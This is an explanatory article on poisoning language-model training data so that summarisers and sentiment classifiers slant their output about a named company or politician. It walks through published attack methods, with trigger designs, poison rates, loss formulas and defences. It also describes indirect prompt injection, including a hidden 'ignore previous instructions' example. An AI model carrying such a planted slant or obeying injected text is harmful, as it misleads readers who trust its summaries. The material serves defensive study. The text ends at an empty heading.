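# Data poisoning of language models and the risk of slanted news summaries and sentiment analysis

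## How training data shapes what a model says about a name

Data poisoning means adding or altering text in a language model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next, and it learns to do this from a huge collection of existing writing, called its corpus. Anyone who can add to the corpus has some chance of shifting the predictions. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data.

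Data poisoning can change how a model treats one entity, meaning a named person, company, product, institution or country. This is less noticeable than making a model write insecure code or leak secrets, which are often the focus of warnings about poisoning. News summarisers are an obvious target because someone who reads a summary may never open the article. So is sentiment analysis, the automatic rating of text as positive or negative, often towards a particular entity. A model biased towards a company would rate bad news about it as only mildly negative.

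Suppose a news agency publishes this invented report:

> Tarrow Ferries will recall 40 of its 210 electric ferries after inspectors found faulty battery seals, the company said on Tuesday. Smoke from one battery injured two crew members in March. Tarrow expects the repairs to cost $30 million. A union official said managers had known of the fault since January; Tarrow said it acted as soon as tests confirmed the fault. Quarterly revenue rose 8 per cent to $410 million.

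A neutral summary might run:

> Tarrow Ferries is recalling 40 electric ferries with faulty battery seals after smoke injured two crew members in March. A union official said managers had known of the fault since January. Tarrow said it acted as soon as tests confirmed it.

And a flattering one:

> Tarrow Ferries expects to spend $30 million repairing battery seals on 40 of its 210 electric ferries, and said it acted as soon as tests confirmed a fault. Quarterly revenue rose 8 per cent to $410 million.

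Both versions read well, and the article supports every statement in them. The flattering version leaves out the injuries, the union's charge and the word "recall". A business editor might have written it in good faith. It becomes a problem if a model always writes this way about Tarrow but never about its competitors.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes in its notice on model training as chunks of text often only a few characters long. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well. If the name Tarrow Ferries mostly appears near "reliable" and "on time", the model learns to give such words a higher probability whenever the name appears, even though nobody wrote a rule about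 the company. That tendency can carry over into tasks unrelated to the original pages, such as summarising a report of a recall.

Most of this text comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model with a published data recipe. Its pretraining mix contained about 6 trillion tokens, 76.1 per cent of them from web pages collected by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly crawls and archives billions of pages (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Commercial developers draw on a wider range of sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion text tokens and lists Common Crawl, datasets from the sharing platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed and private collections, pages fetched by the company's own crawler, chats from users who allowed it, and text generated by other models. The suppliers at this stage therefore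 include more or less everyone who publishes online. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that "[a]lmost anyone can create this content".

Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less text, chosen with more care. In instruction tuning, each example pairs a request with a good response, such as a news article with a summary of it. Developers usually then have people compare several answers, and train the model to produce the preferred kind more often. Fine-tuning data comes from employees, paid contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers who share datasets. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations typically depend on crowdsourcing or open-source contributions for instruction data, and that attackers can exploit the difficulty of vetting it. A newspaper or bank that takes a finished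 model may fine-tune it again on its own archive, which adds another group of data suppliers.

Unlike training, retrieval happens only when somebody asks a question. The system searches the web or a private store of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. The model's weights don't change. According to Anthropic's notice, a trained model has no access to its original training data, so a chatbot that cites this morning's article about Tarrow found it by searching. Anyone who can publish a page that ranks well, or write to the private store, can supply the text that retrieval adds.

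The same web page can reach a model through both training data and retrieval. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, writes that material from the Pravda network, a Russian-linked publishing operation, may enter by either route. The route matters most when someone wants to undo the damage. A search operator can remove a false page from its index in an afternoon, but what a model learned in training stays in its weights until someone retrains or edits it.

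### Poison rates, triggers and backdoors

The poison rate is the share of training tokens or training examples that the attacker supplied, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two was counted. The average web document is about 1,400 tokens long, based on the figures in *Olmo 3*. A thousand planted pages of that length would make up roughly 0.00002 per cent of the tokens in the mix. A hundred planted pairs in an instruction-tuning set of 10,000 would make up 1 per cent of the examples, with a tenth as many planted documents.

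A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or name, called the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes the attacker's two aims as a high success rate when the trigger is present and unchanged behaviour and ability when it is absent.

Early attacks on language models used odd strings such as "cf" as triggers, which someone then had to insert into the input. A company's name is a much more convenient trigger because journalists already use it when they write about the company. The term "identity trigger", from *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), fits this case, since the attacker doesn't alter the text that the finished model reads and relies on suitable text arriving by itself. If the trigger were the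 name Tarrow, every article about that company would activate the backdoor.

Some planted behaviour is triggered by a task instead of a word. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on instruction tuning, studies poisoned examples that contain no trigger word. These examples make a model insert the attacker's chosen content into its answers on one task while it behaves normally on others. For example, a poisoned model might name Tarrow whenever someone asks which ferry to buy.

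### Four causes of the same flattering summary

A reader of the flattering summary of the Tarrow recall cannot tell from the words alone how it came about. Somebody may have poisoned the training data by planting favourable pages before pretraining or slanted summaries before fine-tuning. Hershkovitz defines poisoning as the intentional manipulation or corruption of training data with the goal of subverting what the model learns.

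The same output can also come from ordinary bias in the corpus. Perhaps Tarrow issues three press releases a week and its critics publish twice a year. The model picks up the company's tone even though the releases were written to reach customers, with no thought of language models. Tests on the finished model cannot reveal a motive, so evidence of poisoning has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of the pages. Some cases are harder to classify, as when an organisation floods the web with favourable copy for human readers while knowing that crawlers collect it.

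A third explanation is live search. Someone publishes a false page about Tarrow's inspections, the system retrieves it, and the model repeats it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) distinguishes conventional data poisoning, which changes the training data and through it the model's parameters, from poisoning a retrieval store, which changes only the outside documents and can affect answers without retraining.

The document itself may also contain a hidden instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. A press release could likewise include an instruction to praise Tarrow, written in white text on a white page. David C explains that this technique, usually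 called indirect prompt injection, works because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Unlike a page that misleads through false claims, a page with a hidden instruction need not contain any false statements.

Sources use the term "poisoning" differently. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists poisoned content and injected instructions as separate mechanisms, but NIST classifies the poisoning of a retrieval store as indirect prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) uses "AI Recommendation Poisoning" for a technique that does not touch training data. Over 60 days, its researchers found about 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages and in emails. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request to summarise the page and remember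 the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored that in its memory, later conversations could be slanted too. In Microsoft's hypothetical news example, an assistant that has stored one outlet as the most reliable source keeps taking its headlines and framing from that outlet, while the user believes the overview is balanced. The prompts were only attempts, and Microsoft notes that their success varied between assistants and over time. Still, they are good evidence that ordinary businesses will try to tilt what a model says about them when it is easy to do.

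### Why a slant is harder to catch than an error

If the summary had wrongly said that 400 ferries were recalled, anyone with the article could have caught the error. But a summary can be slanted without contradicting the article, because an article has many acceptable summaries and some are more favorable than others.

Fendley and colleagues distinguish an attacker's "concrete task", a fixed change to the output such as inserting a particular word, from a "meta-task", a condition that many different outputs can meet. They take the idea of a meta-task from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who trained news summarisers to favour a chosen name. If φ(y) is a score between 0 and 1 for how favourable a summary y is to Tarrow, then the summaries of the recall story that would pass a strict fact-checker vary widely in φ(y). The attacker needs the model to choose from the high-scoring ones, and fact-checking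 would not catch this slant.

Planted text can slant a summary through small changes in word choice. At the first verb, an unaltered model might give "recall" a probability of 0.7 and "repair" 0.3 (illustrative figures). Planted text that swaps these probabilities makes the gentler word more common without making any sentence wrong. The same can happen where the model could mention either the injured crew or the revenue. The result is spin, a slant in the output about an entity that leaves the text fluent and on topic.

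A single summary can rarely prove a slant. The evidence comes from comparing a model's average treatment of Tarrow across many articles with its treatment of other firms in comparable articles. Routine quality tests do not make that comparison. They measure general performance on clean examples, and Hershkovitz observes that a well-made poisoned model keeps its high accuracy on these and passes. A backdoor is even harder to find by chance, because a test set that does not mention Tarrow will never trigger it.

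### Where an attacker can stand

It is unclear how often anyone has done this to a model in public use. Hershkovitz calls attacks on the training stages of deployed language models "largely theoretical", although the same memorandum's summary calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The first statement is narrower and a better guide to the training of deployed chatbots. What an attacker could do depends on their position in the supply of text and models.

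The web author's position is the easiest for an attacker to reach, but it gives the least control. The author decides what the pages say, how many there are and when they appear. The developer controls whether a crawler collects them, whether a filter removes them, how much of the corpus they make up and what fine-tuning does afterwards. Developers also disclose little about their data. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the private datasets it obtained from third parties only as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts". In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, reviewed the disclosures required by the EU's AI Act and published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. This secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to know where to plant text and for outsiders to check whether anyone has.

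A dataset contributor can demonstrate the wanted behaviour directly, with an article as the request and a flattering summary as the response. In *PoisonForge*, the contributor can add a small number of instruction-and-response pairs but cannot change the base model's weights, the training algorithm, the order of the data or the instructions that the model receives in use. The pairs must get past whoever reviews the dataset, but a slanted summary can still be accurate, which makes it hard for reviewers to reject, as it does for fact-checkers. Fendley and colleagues call poisoned examples "clean label" if a human judge would mark their answers as correct, and an accurate but flattering summary nearly meets that definition. Someone who maintains a dataset could also slant it by deleting the unflattering examples, a method that Fendley and colleagues describe as understudied.

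The supplier of a fine-tuned model controls the training examples and procedure, and can test the slant before release. Fendley and colleagues call an attack "model poisoning" if it changes the training procedure and "data poisoning" if it changes only the data. The supplier cannot control who adopts the model, which articles they give it or whether they train it further. Further training may not remove the slant, since NIST reports that backdoors in pretrained models can survive it. A newsroom that has downloaded a complete copy of its summariser may also be unable to look for the cause in the training data because, as *From Tokens To Agents* stresses, a model's weights can be open when its data is not.

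## Planting a fixed sentiment towards a name with labelled examples

Before chatbots became common, a dataset contributor who wanted to change how a model treated a name had a simpler target, the sentiment classifier. A classifier learns from sentences labelled positive or negative, so the contributor only has to submit sentences about Tarrow Ferries, even complaints, with positive labels. The weakness of this method is that anyone who notices Tarrow's suspiciously good ratings can search the dataset for the company's name and delete what they find.

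Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, found a way round that search. They chose the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die" as the trigger, added 50 examples that did not contain it to a training set of 67,439, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on the mixture. They then replaced the main noun phrase in each of 100 negative sentences with the title, and the model rated 49 per cent of them positive. When the 50 planted examples did contain the title, the model rated all of them positive. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 94.8 to 94.7 per cent at worst.

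### How a text can affect a name it never mentions

A classifier doesn't keep a separate opinion for each phrase. It turns every text into a list of numbers and applies the same weights to all of them. One training example therefore nudges the ratings of many other texts, including some that share no words with it. Wallace and colleagues looked for examples whose side effects fell on James Bond. They wanted a planted set P that makes the following quantity small:

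L_adv(θ*), where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(C ∪ P; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and C is the clean data. The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the developer finds the weights θ* that best fit the clean and planted examples together. L_adv measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal of making it label negative sentences about the film as positive.

Solving this exactly would require training a model to completion for every candidate. The researchers instead approximated the training run with a single step, and used the result to replace words in the candidates until no words from the title remained. They crafted the examples using their own models and tested them on newly trained ones, so the attack didn't require access to the victim's weights.

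It is only partly clear why the attack works. One guess is that the model represents the planted sentences much as it represents James Bond sentences, even though the two share no words. Some planted sentences were close to the Bond sentences in the model's internal representations, but many were further away than ordinary training examples. The effect also extends beyond old classifiers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) planted favourable sentiment towards named targets in newer models, including GPT-4.1, using examples that never mention those targets.

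Wallace and colleagues also tested the attack on a model that writes text. They fine-tuned it on about 50,000 Reddit comments plus planted examples meant to turn it against the "Apple iPhone", then had it continue that phrase 100 times and judged the results by hand. This was harder than flipping a label. Even when the planted examples named the phone, it took at least 50 of them to produce negative sentences. With 150 examples that didn't name it, nearly 20 per cent of the continuations were negative.

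The planted sentences often read as broken English, but this was of limited help to a defender. The team ranked the training sentences by how improbable they were according to another language model. A reviewer who read the top 622, about 9 per cent of those ranked, would have found 18 of the 50 planted sentences. Real film criticism also contains plenty of odd sentences. Ranking by closeness to the misclassified test sentences worked better, but a defender can only do that after working out which name is affected. Even then, finding 42 of the 50 meant reading 1,555 examples. Ending training early also weakened the attack, but made the model somewhat less accurate.

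### From one task to many

Unlike a sentiment classifier, which does one task, an instruction-tuned model does hundreds, and poison in a few of them might also affect the rest. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, using Tk-Instruct, a family of open models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters (the model's weights, whose number is the usual measure of its size). They trained the models on ten datasets about sentiment or abusive language and spread planted examples over five of them. With roughly 500 examples per dataset, 100 planted ones made up about 2 per cent of the total.

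They then inserted "James Bond" into negative examples from 13 other tasks that the model had not seen in training. With 100 mislabelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the favourable answer 92.8 per cent of the time. Some of the tasks asked whether a comment contained a threat, an insult or hate speech. The favourable answer to these was "no", and the name made the model more likely to give it. A company that used such a model to moderate comments would let through abuse that mentioned the favoured name.

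The mislabelled examples worked because their labels contradicted the other words in the sentence. If those words are hostile and the label is positive, the model can reduce its error by treating the name as strong evidence of positivity. It gains less from relying on the name when the other words fit the label. The attack was weaker with correct labels, but 100 correctly labelled examples still produced 55.6 per cent misclassification and 400 produced 77.6 per cent.

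A second experiment used planted examples to make the model fail at any task whenever the name appeared. The failures spread to many kinds of task outside the training set, which shows how broadly an association with a name can generalize. The poisoned model's answers to inputs containing the name averaged two characters. An editor would notice a two-character summary at once, so this experiment is a poor model of a slant.

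### What it costs to remove surprising examples

Wan and colleagues also tested a filter that needs no knowledge of the name. During training, each example has a loss, a number that is high when the model assigns the given answer a low probability. A hostile sentence labelled positive should have a high loss, at least at first. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over the data, then discarded the 6.3 per cent of examples with the highest loss, which removed half of the planted examples. After retraining, misclassification fell from 92.8 to 35.2 per cent, and accuracy on clean data fell by 3.0 per cent.

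Filtering out the examples that the model predicts poorly has to be done at the right time. After six passes the model has learned to predict the planted examples well, so catching half of them would have meant discarding 53.2 per cent of the training set. Before any fine-tuning, the model predicts almost every example poorly, and catching half would have meant discarding 22.4 per cent. Stopping training after two passes worked rather well by comparison, cutting the attack's success to 21.4 per cent and reducing accuracy by 4.5 per cent.

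A developer who doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the data can measure the drawbacks of either defence but not its benefit. A team under pressure to ship a better model therefore has a reason to skip both.

### Steering answers about a politician

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) moved from labels, a narrow kind of output, to free text. They aimed to make a model respond to every request about Joe Biden, for example, as if the request included an instruction to describe him negatively. Unlike in ordinary prompt injection, nobody adds anything when the model is in use. The instruction is "virtual" because the model has learned its effect from examples.

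To make the examples, the researchers had one model write requests about Biden and another, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answer them under an instruction to be subtly negative. They then deleted the instruction and kept the requests and answers. They tested the attack on Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 pairs of requests and answers, and measured the share of its answers to 200 new open-ended requests about Biden that were negative.

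Unpoisoned Alpaca gave no negative answers about Biden. With 52 planted pairs, 0.1 per cent of the training examples, 40 per cent of the answers were negative. Half as many pairs gave 26 per cent, and ten times as many gave only 44.5 per cent. The researchers think the effect levels off because some requests leave no room for criticism, such as asking which president Biden served under. ChatGPT rated the answers from −5 to +5, and anything below zero counted as negative, so the 40 per cent includes mild criticism as well as harsh.

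The slant barely spread beyond the targeted name. At the highest of these doses, the share of negative answers rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent for Kamala Harris and from 35.5 to 36.0 per cent for Donald Trump. Quality scores on general requests stayed about the same.

Other topics gave different results. These are the shares of negative answers, in per cent, with 520 planted pairs:

| Topic | Alpaca, unpoisoned | Alpaca, poisoned | text-davinci-003, openly told to be negative |
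|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that a model's view of OpenAI was easier to override because the company was fairly new and the pretraining corpus contained less about it. If so, a small ferry operator would be more exposed than a president. But the last column shows that, on all three topics, the poisoned model came within a few points of the model that wrote its planted answers. Abortion may therefore have been harder to steer only because the planted answers about it were less negative, a simpler explanation that the experiment can't separate from the first.

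Instructing the trained Alpaca model to avoid bias made almost no difference. Filtering the training data helped more. The researchers had ChatGPT score every pair for accuracy and kept only those with high scores. This brought negative answers about Biden back to roughly the level of a clean model, but it left only about 9,200 of the 52,000 pairs.

The filter also did much worse against praise of Biden. The dataset sizes and poison rates that the researchers report imply that about 20 per cent of the planted praise survived, compared with about 3 per cent of the planted criticism. About 18 per cent of the whole dataset survived, so the filter was no better at removing praise of Biden than at removing ordinary data. It did catch nearly all of the planted praise for OpenAI, and it isn't obvious why the results differ.

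Adding balanced examples is another defence. When Yan and colleagues kept the planted pairs at 0.5 per cent of the data and added twice as many neutral pairs about Biden, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5 to 13.0 per cent. This is useful for a handful of prominent names, but no developer can write balanced examples for every company and politician a user might ask about.

### Ten examples in a thousand

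The models in these experiments are old, and each team chose its own targets and measures. *PoisonForge*, published in May 2026, ran the same attacks on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, from five families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Each training set had 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 planted ones, which made the model mention a chosen item, such as the year 1997 or the name Guatemala, in its poems or stories.

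On the poem task, the item appeared in 38.8 per cent of outputs on average across all models and attack designs. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective design placed the item in more than 70 per cent of outputs, and the highest rate was 91.5 per cent, for Qwen-3-8B. On tasks that the attack didn't target, the item appeared in about 0.5 per cent of outputs, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

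Repeating a fixed item five times in each planted response, instead of mentioning it once, raised the average success rate from 26.0 to 57.7 per cent. With five mentions, replacing the fixed item with a category, such as any year from a list, raised the success rate for years from 64.5 to 77.9 per cent but lowered it for people's names from 50.4 to 12.7 per cent. The models seem to have learned a rule for years, because most of the years they produced had never appeared in the planted examples. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three from the examples.

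Longer outputs were harder to poison. For a fixed string mentioned once, success fell from 33.7 per cent at 100 words to 26.0 at 500 and 11.4 at 1,000, probably because one word in a thousand is a weak signal to learn from. Average success was 38.8 per cent for poems written from a title but only 12.3 per cent for stories that had to include a list of supplied facts. A news summary is similarly tied to its source, so it would probably be difficult to force in a name the source doesn't mention. But a summary can be slanted without adding a name, and the benchmark measures only mentions of a name, not the sentiment towards it.

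The main experiments in *PoisonForge* used LoRA, a popular method that needs relatively little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. When *PoisonForge* retrained all the weights of three models instead, the attack's average success rate dropped from 43.1 to 4.7 per cent. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), fully retrained 72 poisoned models, and in 16 of them the planted content appeared in at least 60 per cent of answers. All 16 had used the higher learning rate, which means larger adjustments at each training step. The protection therefore seems to depend more on gentle training settings than on the choice of method.

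### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Wan and colleagues found that, with 100 planted examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter one, a result they called alarming. Larger models learn more from each example, which is normally an advantage, but here it meant they also learned the poison faster. But in their sabotage experiment, average scores fell more in the smallest model (36.9 points) than in the largest (25.0).

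Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, called the evidence on model size mixed and tested the question again on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. One of their three datasets contained hostile answers about Joe Biden. In most series, larger models picked up the planted behaviour more readily, with Gemma 2 the likely exception. Yan and colleagues saw a mild trend in the same direction when they trained Alpaca models with LoRA, with negative answers about Biden rising from 33.0 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 40.5 per cent at 65 billion. *PoisonForge* found no significant relation with size.

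These results conflict less than they seem to. Bowen and colleagues compared large and small models within a series, while *PoisonForge* pooled different families and varied the attack so much that a modest effect of size could easily go undetected. Larger models are probably more vulnerable on average to this sort of fine-tuning, though not in every case. None of the studies gives a developer reason to expect a bigger model to resist a slanted dataset.

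### Wrong labels and slanted answers

A wrong label and a slanted answer affect a model in the same way. If the planted examples share only a name and a leaning, the model will tend to connect the two. The slant may take longer to learn, though. *ToxScreen* (2026), which presents a method for detecting poisoned models, reports that planting a sentiment took more passes over the data than planting a misclassification.

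A wrong label is easier to catch than a slanted answer because there is a right label to compare it with. A second annotator can relabel the sentence without knowing about the attack, and looking for examples with high loss is a crude, automatic version of the same check. Relabelling doesn't catch correctly labelled poison, because each example is fine by itself and only the selection is skewed. Slanted answers and summaries have no single right version to compare them with, so a reviewer has little reason to reject an answer that is critical of Biden.

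Such answers can be detected. GPT-4 rated the quality of the poisoned Alpaca's answers about Biden at 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the unpoisoned model's. But when Yan and colleagues read the answers themselves, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

The same difficulty arises when someone tests the finished model. A program can count wrong labels, but detecting a slant requires a human or machine judge to decide how favourable each answer is. Sun and colleagues avoided using a judge by searching for words or phrases that recur in a fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original model's. They identified the poisoned task for 56 of 108 models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had clearly worked. Their audit relies on the planted content recurring as the same string. A summariser that favours Tarrow could leave out the injuries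 in one article and soften a verb in the next, leaving no repeated phrase for the audit to find.

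## News summarisers trained to favour a chosen name

A summariser with an ordinary backdoor produces the same planted text whenever the trigger appears. Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023), in *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, built one by fine-tuning T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, to summarise BBC news stories and bills from the US Congress. Their trigger was a short passage about Mars, and the planted summary was a paragraph full of medical terms. Poisoning one training example in a hundred was enough for the attack to work. In an example from the group's follow-up, *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (2024), the article is about housing for people leaving prison in Wales, but the planted summary is about tumour lysis syndrome, a complication of cancer treatment.

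A newsroom would soon drop that summariser. Replacing the medical paragraph with a compliment wouldn't help much, because "Tarrow is a well-run company" would look absurd under a report of smoke on a ferry. The attacker can't write the flattering summary in advance, because it has to suit each article. The recall story needs a gentler verb and a mention of revenue, while a story about a strike would need something else.

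In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) have the attacker choose a test that the summary must pass instead of a text that it must match. They call the technique model spinning and the result a meta-backdoor. The test is a function that returns 1 if an output passes, for instance because a sentiment model rates it positive, and 0 if it fails. A summary can pass the test and still be a fair account of the article, whereas a backdoored sentiment classifier has to give a wrong label.

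An attacker could still have written flattering summaries by hand and added them to the training data. In 2021 that would have taken a great deal of manual work, and the attacker couldn't automate it without already having the kind of model they were trying to build. There might not even be enough articles about a new company to summarise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore looked for a method that needs no slanted examples.

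### Training on a rating

Their method uses a second model, a version of RoBERTa trained to distinguish positive from negative Yelp reviews, to score the summariser's output. During training, the summariser processes an article that contains the trigger, the classifier scores how positive the output is, and the training software adjusts the summariser's weights to make later scores more positive. The classifier's own weights stay fixed.

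There is a technical obstacle. Training works by calculating how a tiny change to each weight would change the score. A summariser gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, and the picking breaks this calculation, because a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the same word on top. The researchers skipped the picking and gave the judge a blend of all the candidate words. If the summariser gives "recall" a probability of 0.7 and "repair" 0.3, the judge receives seven parts "recall" and three parts "repair". A little more "repair" makes the rating a little more positive, so the software can tell which way to move the weights. In symbols, the rating is

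φ(σ(θ(x)) × W)

where θ(x) is the summariser's raw scores for each token given article x, σ turns the scores into probabilities, W is the table of number lists that represent words inside the judge, and φ is the judge. The paper calls the blends "pseudo-words".

The method also needs articles that mention the trigger. The researchers copied each training article, found a name that appeared in both the article and its human-written summary, and replaced that name with the trigger in both places. When they put the trigger only in the article, the model learned never to mention it in a summary.

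Training then minimises a loss with four parts:

ℓ = α·L_sum(x, y) + (1 − α)·L_sent(x\*, z) + (1/c)·[α·L_sum(x\*, ỹ) + (1 − α)·L_sent(x, z̄)]

L_sum measures how far the model is from reproducing a human-written summary, and L_sent measures how far the judge's rating is from the one the attacker wants. Here x is an ordinary article and y is its human-written summary, while x\* and ỹ are the same article and summary with the trigger inserted. The attacker's desired rating is z, in this case "positive", and z̄ is the opposite rating.

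The term L_sum(x, y) trains the model on ordinary articles as usual, and L_sent(x\*, z) rewards positive summaries when the trigger is present. Of the two terms in square brackets, one keeps summaries accurate when the trigger is present, and the other pushes summaries of ordinary articles slightly towards the negative to stop the positive slant from spreading to them. α sets the balance between accuracy and sentiment, and a larger c makes the bracketed terms weaker.

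The researchers tried several values of c, and the results show why the bracket matters. Without it, the judge rated 99.5 per cent of the summaries positive when the trigger was present, but they barely overlapped with the human summaries. The model had learned to produce text that the judge rated positive but that had nothing to do with the article. With the bracket at full strength, only 43.1 per cent of summaries were rated positive when the trigger was present, and the share for ordinary articles fell to 21.7 per cent. Setting c to 4 gave the best compromise.

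### Results on BBC articles

The main experiment used BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters, and XSum, a dataset of 204,045 BBC articles with short summaries. To avoid controversial examples, the researchers chose "Bolshevik" as the trigger. They trained on a single graphics card and aimed to keep each run under a day.

The judge rated 41.2 per cent of the original model's summaries positive. It rated 65.3 per cent of the spun model's summaries positive when the article contained the trigger and 40.3 per cent when it didn't. ROUGE-1, a score out of 100 for the words a summary shares with a human-written one, fell from 41.7 to 40.2 with the trigger and rose slightly without it.

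About 59 per cent of the original summaries were negative, so the method turned a net two-fifths of those positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say about a third of all the summaries stayed negative because the effect depends on where the trigger appears in the article, which the attacker can't control, and because some stories have no coherent positive summary. Spinning towards the negative raised the negative share from 58.8 to 73.6 per cent, a smaller change in percentage points but a similar fraction of the summaries that weren't already negative.

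In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that a lion has escaped from a South African park, a week after a lion at another park killed a tourist. The original model's summary began, "A three-year-old lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park". The positively spun model produced, "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa." A negatively spun model kept the plain wording but added that a lion had mauled a woman a week earlier.

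"Badass" is a clumsy addition that any editor would delete. The negative version is much closer to real spin because it slants the summary by selecting a fact from the article, just as the flattering summary of the Tarrow recall slanted the story by leaving facts out.

The headline figure has two problems. The same model guided the training and scored the test summaries, so some of the gain may come from wordings that this particular model scores highly. It also scored the sentiment of the whole summary, not the sentiment towards the trigger. None of the spun summaries of the lion story mentions the trigger word. If an article reported that a rival had beaten Tarrow in court, a glowing summary of the rival's victory would count as a success for Tarrow's propagandist.

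The researchers also tried 15 other triggers. The rise in positive summaries ranged from 8.4 points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla". It was between 8 and 12 points for seven triggers and more than 21 for the other eight. A name's frequency in the dataset doesn't explain the gap, since the upper group included both "Twitter" and the rare "Bale Group", and the lower group included both "United Nations" and the rare "Studebaker". Three invented names, including "Marsha Mellow", were also in the upper group, so a company can be a target before anyone has written about it.

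### What ROUGE counts

ROUGE, the standard automatic measure of summary quality, compares a model's summary with one written by a human. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest matching sequence. Each score combines the share of the model's summary that matches the human's with the share of the human's summary that matches the model's.

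Suppose a journalist summarised the Tarrow story as "Tarrow recalls 40 ferries after smoke injures two crew", and three models changed one word each:

| Model's summary | Effect of the change | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tarrow recalls 40 ferries after smoke **hurts** two crew | None | 88.9 |
| Tarrow **repairs** 40 ferries after smoke injures two crew | Softer | 88.9 |
| Tarrow recalls 40 ferries after smoke injures **no** crew | False | 88.9 |

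All three share eight of nine words with the journalist's version, and their ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores are identical too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that ROUGE doesn't measure truthfulness or coherence, and their own examples show this. The "badass" summary scored 48.5 on ROUGE-1, against 47.6 for the original model's. Another article described an election campaign in Livingston, a Scottish town whose mines have closed. The positively spun summary reported a strong sense of optimism and placed the town on the banks of the Clyde, a river the article never mentions. It scored 37.3, against 32.1 for the original model's summary.

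A routine test would also dilute the 1.5-point drop, because it applies only to articles with the trigger. If one test article in a thousand mentioned Tarrow, the average score would fall by 0.0015 points.

Jiang and colleagues also point out that when an attack only adds "The following news is fake:" to the start of each summary, ROUGE scores are nearly the same whether or not the attack works. They propose counting planted phrases directly, but this doesn't help detect spin.

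### Weaker results elsewhere

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov repeated the experiment on four other datasets, two of them news. The percentages below are summaries that the judge rated positive.

| Dataset | Original model | Spun, no trigger | Spun, with trigger | ROUGE-1, original to spun with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC news) | 41.2 | 40.3 | 65.3 | 41.7 to 40.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 42.7 | 40.2 | 54.3 | 42.2 to 40.8 |
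| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 48.9 | 48.4 | 51.3 | 38.6 to 35.0 |
| SAMSum (short dialogues) | 52.3 | 50.7 | 75.8 | 48.0 to 46.5 |
| BIGPATENT (US patents) | 83.6 | 44.3 | 91.7 | 40.1 to 39.9 |

The gain on CNN/DailyMail was 11.6 points, half the gain on XSum. On Newsroom, the most varied of the news collections, it was only about 2.5 points, and summary quality dropped more than anywhere else, so an attacker would gain little there. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Summaries in CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom may stay closer to the articles' own sentences, which would leave less freedom to choose kinder words.

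The failure was different for patents. The original model's summaries were already mostly positive, and the term meant to stop leakage cut the share of positive summaries for ordinary patents from 83.6 to 44.3 per cent. Anyone comparing the two models would have noticed that summaries of patents without the trigger had changed.

### Passing the slant to another model

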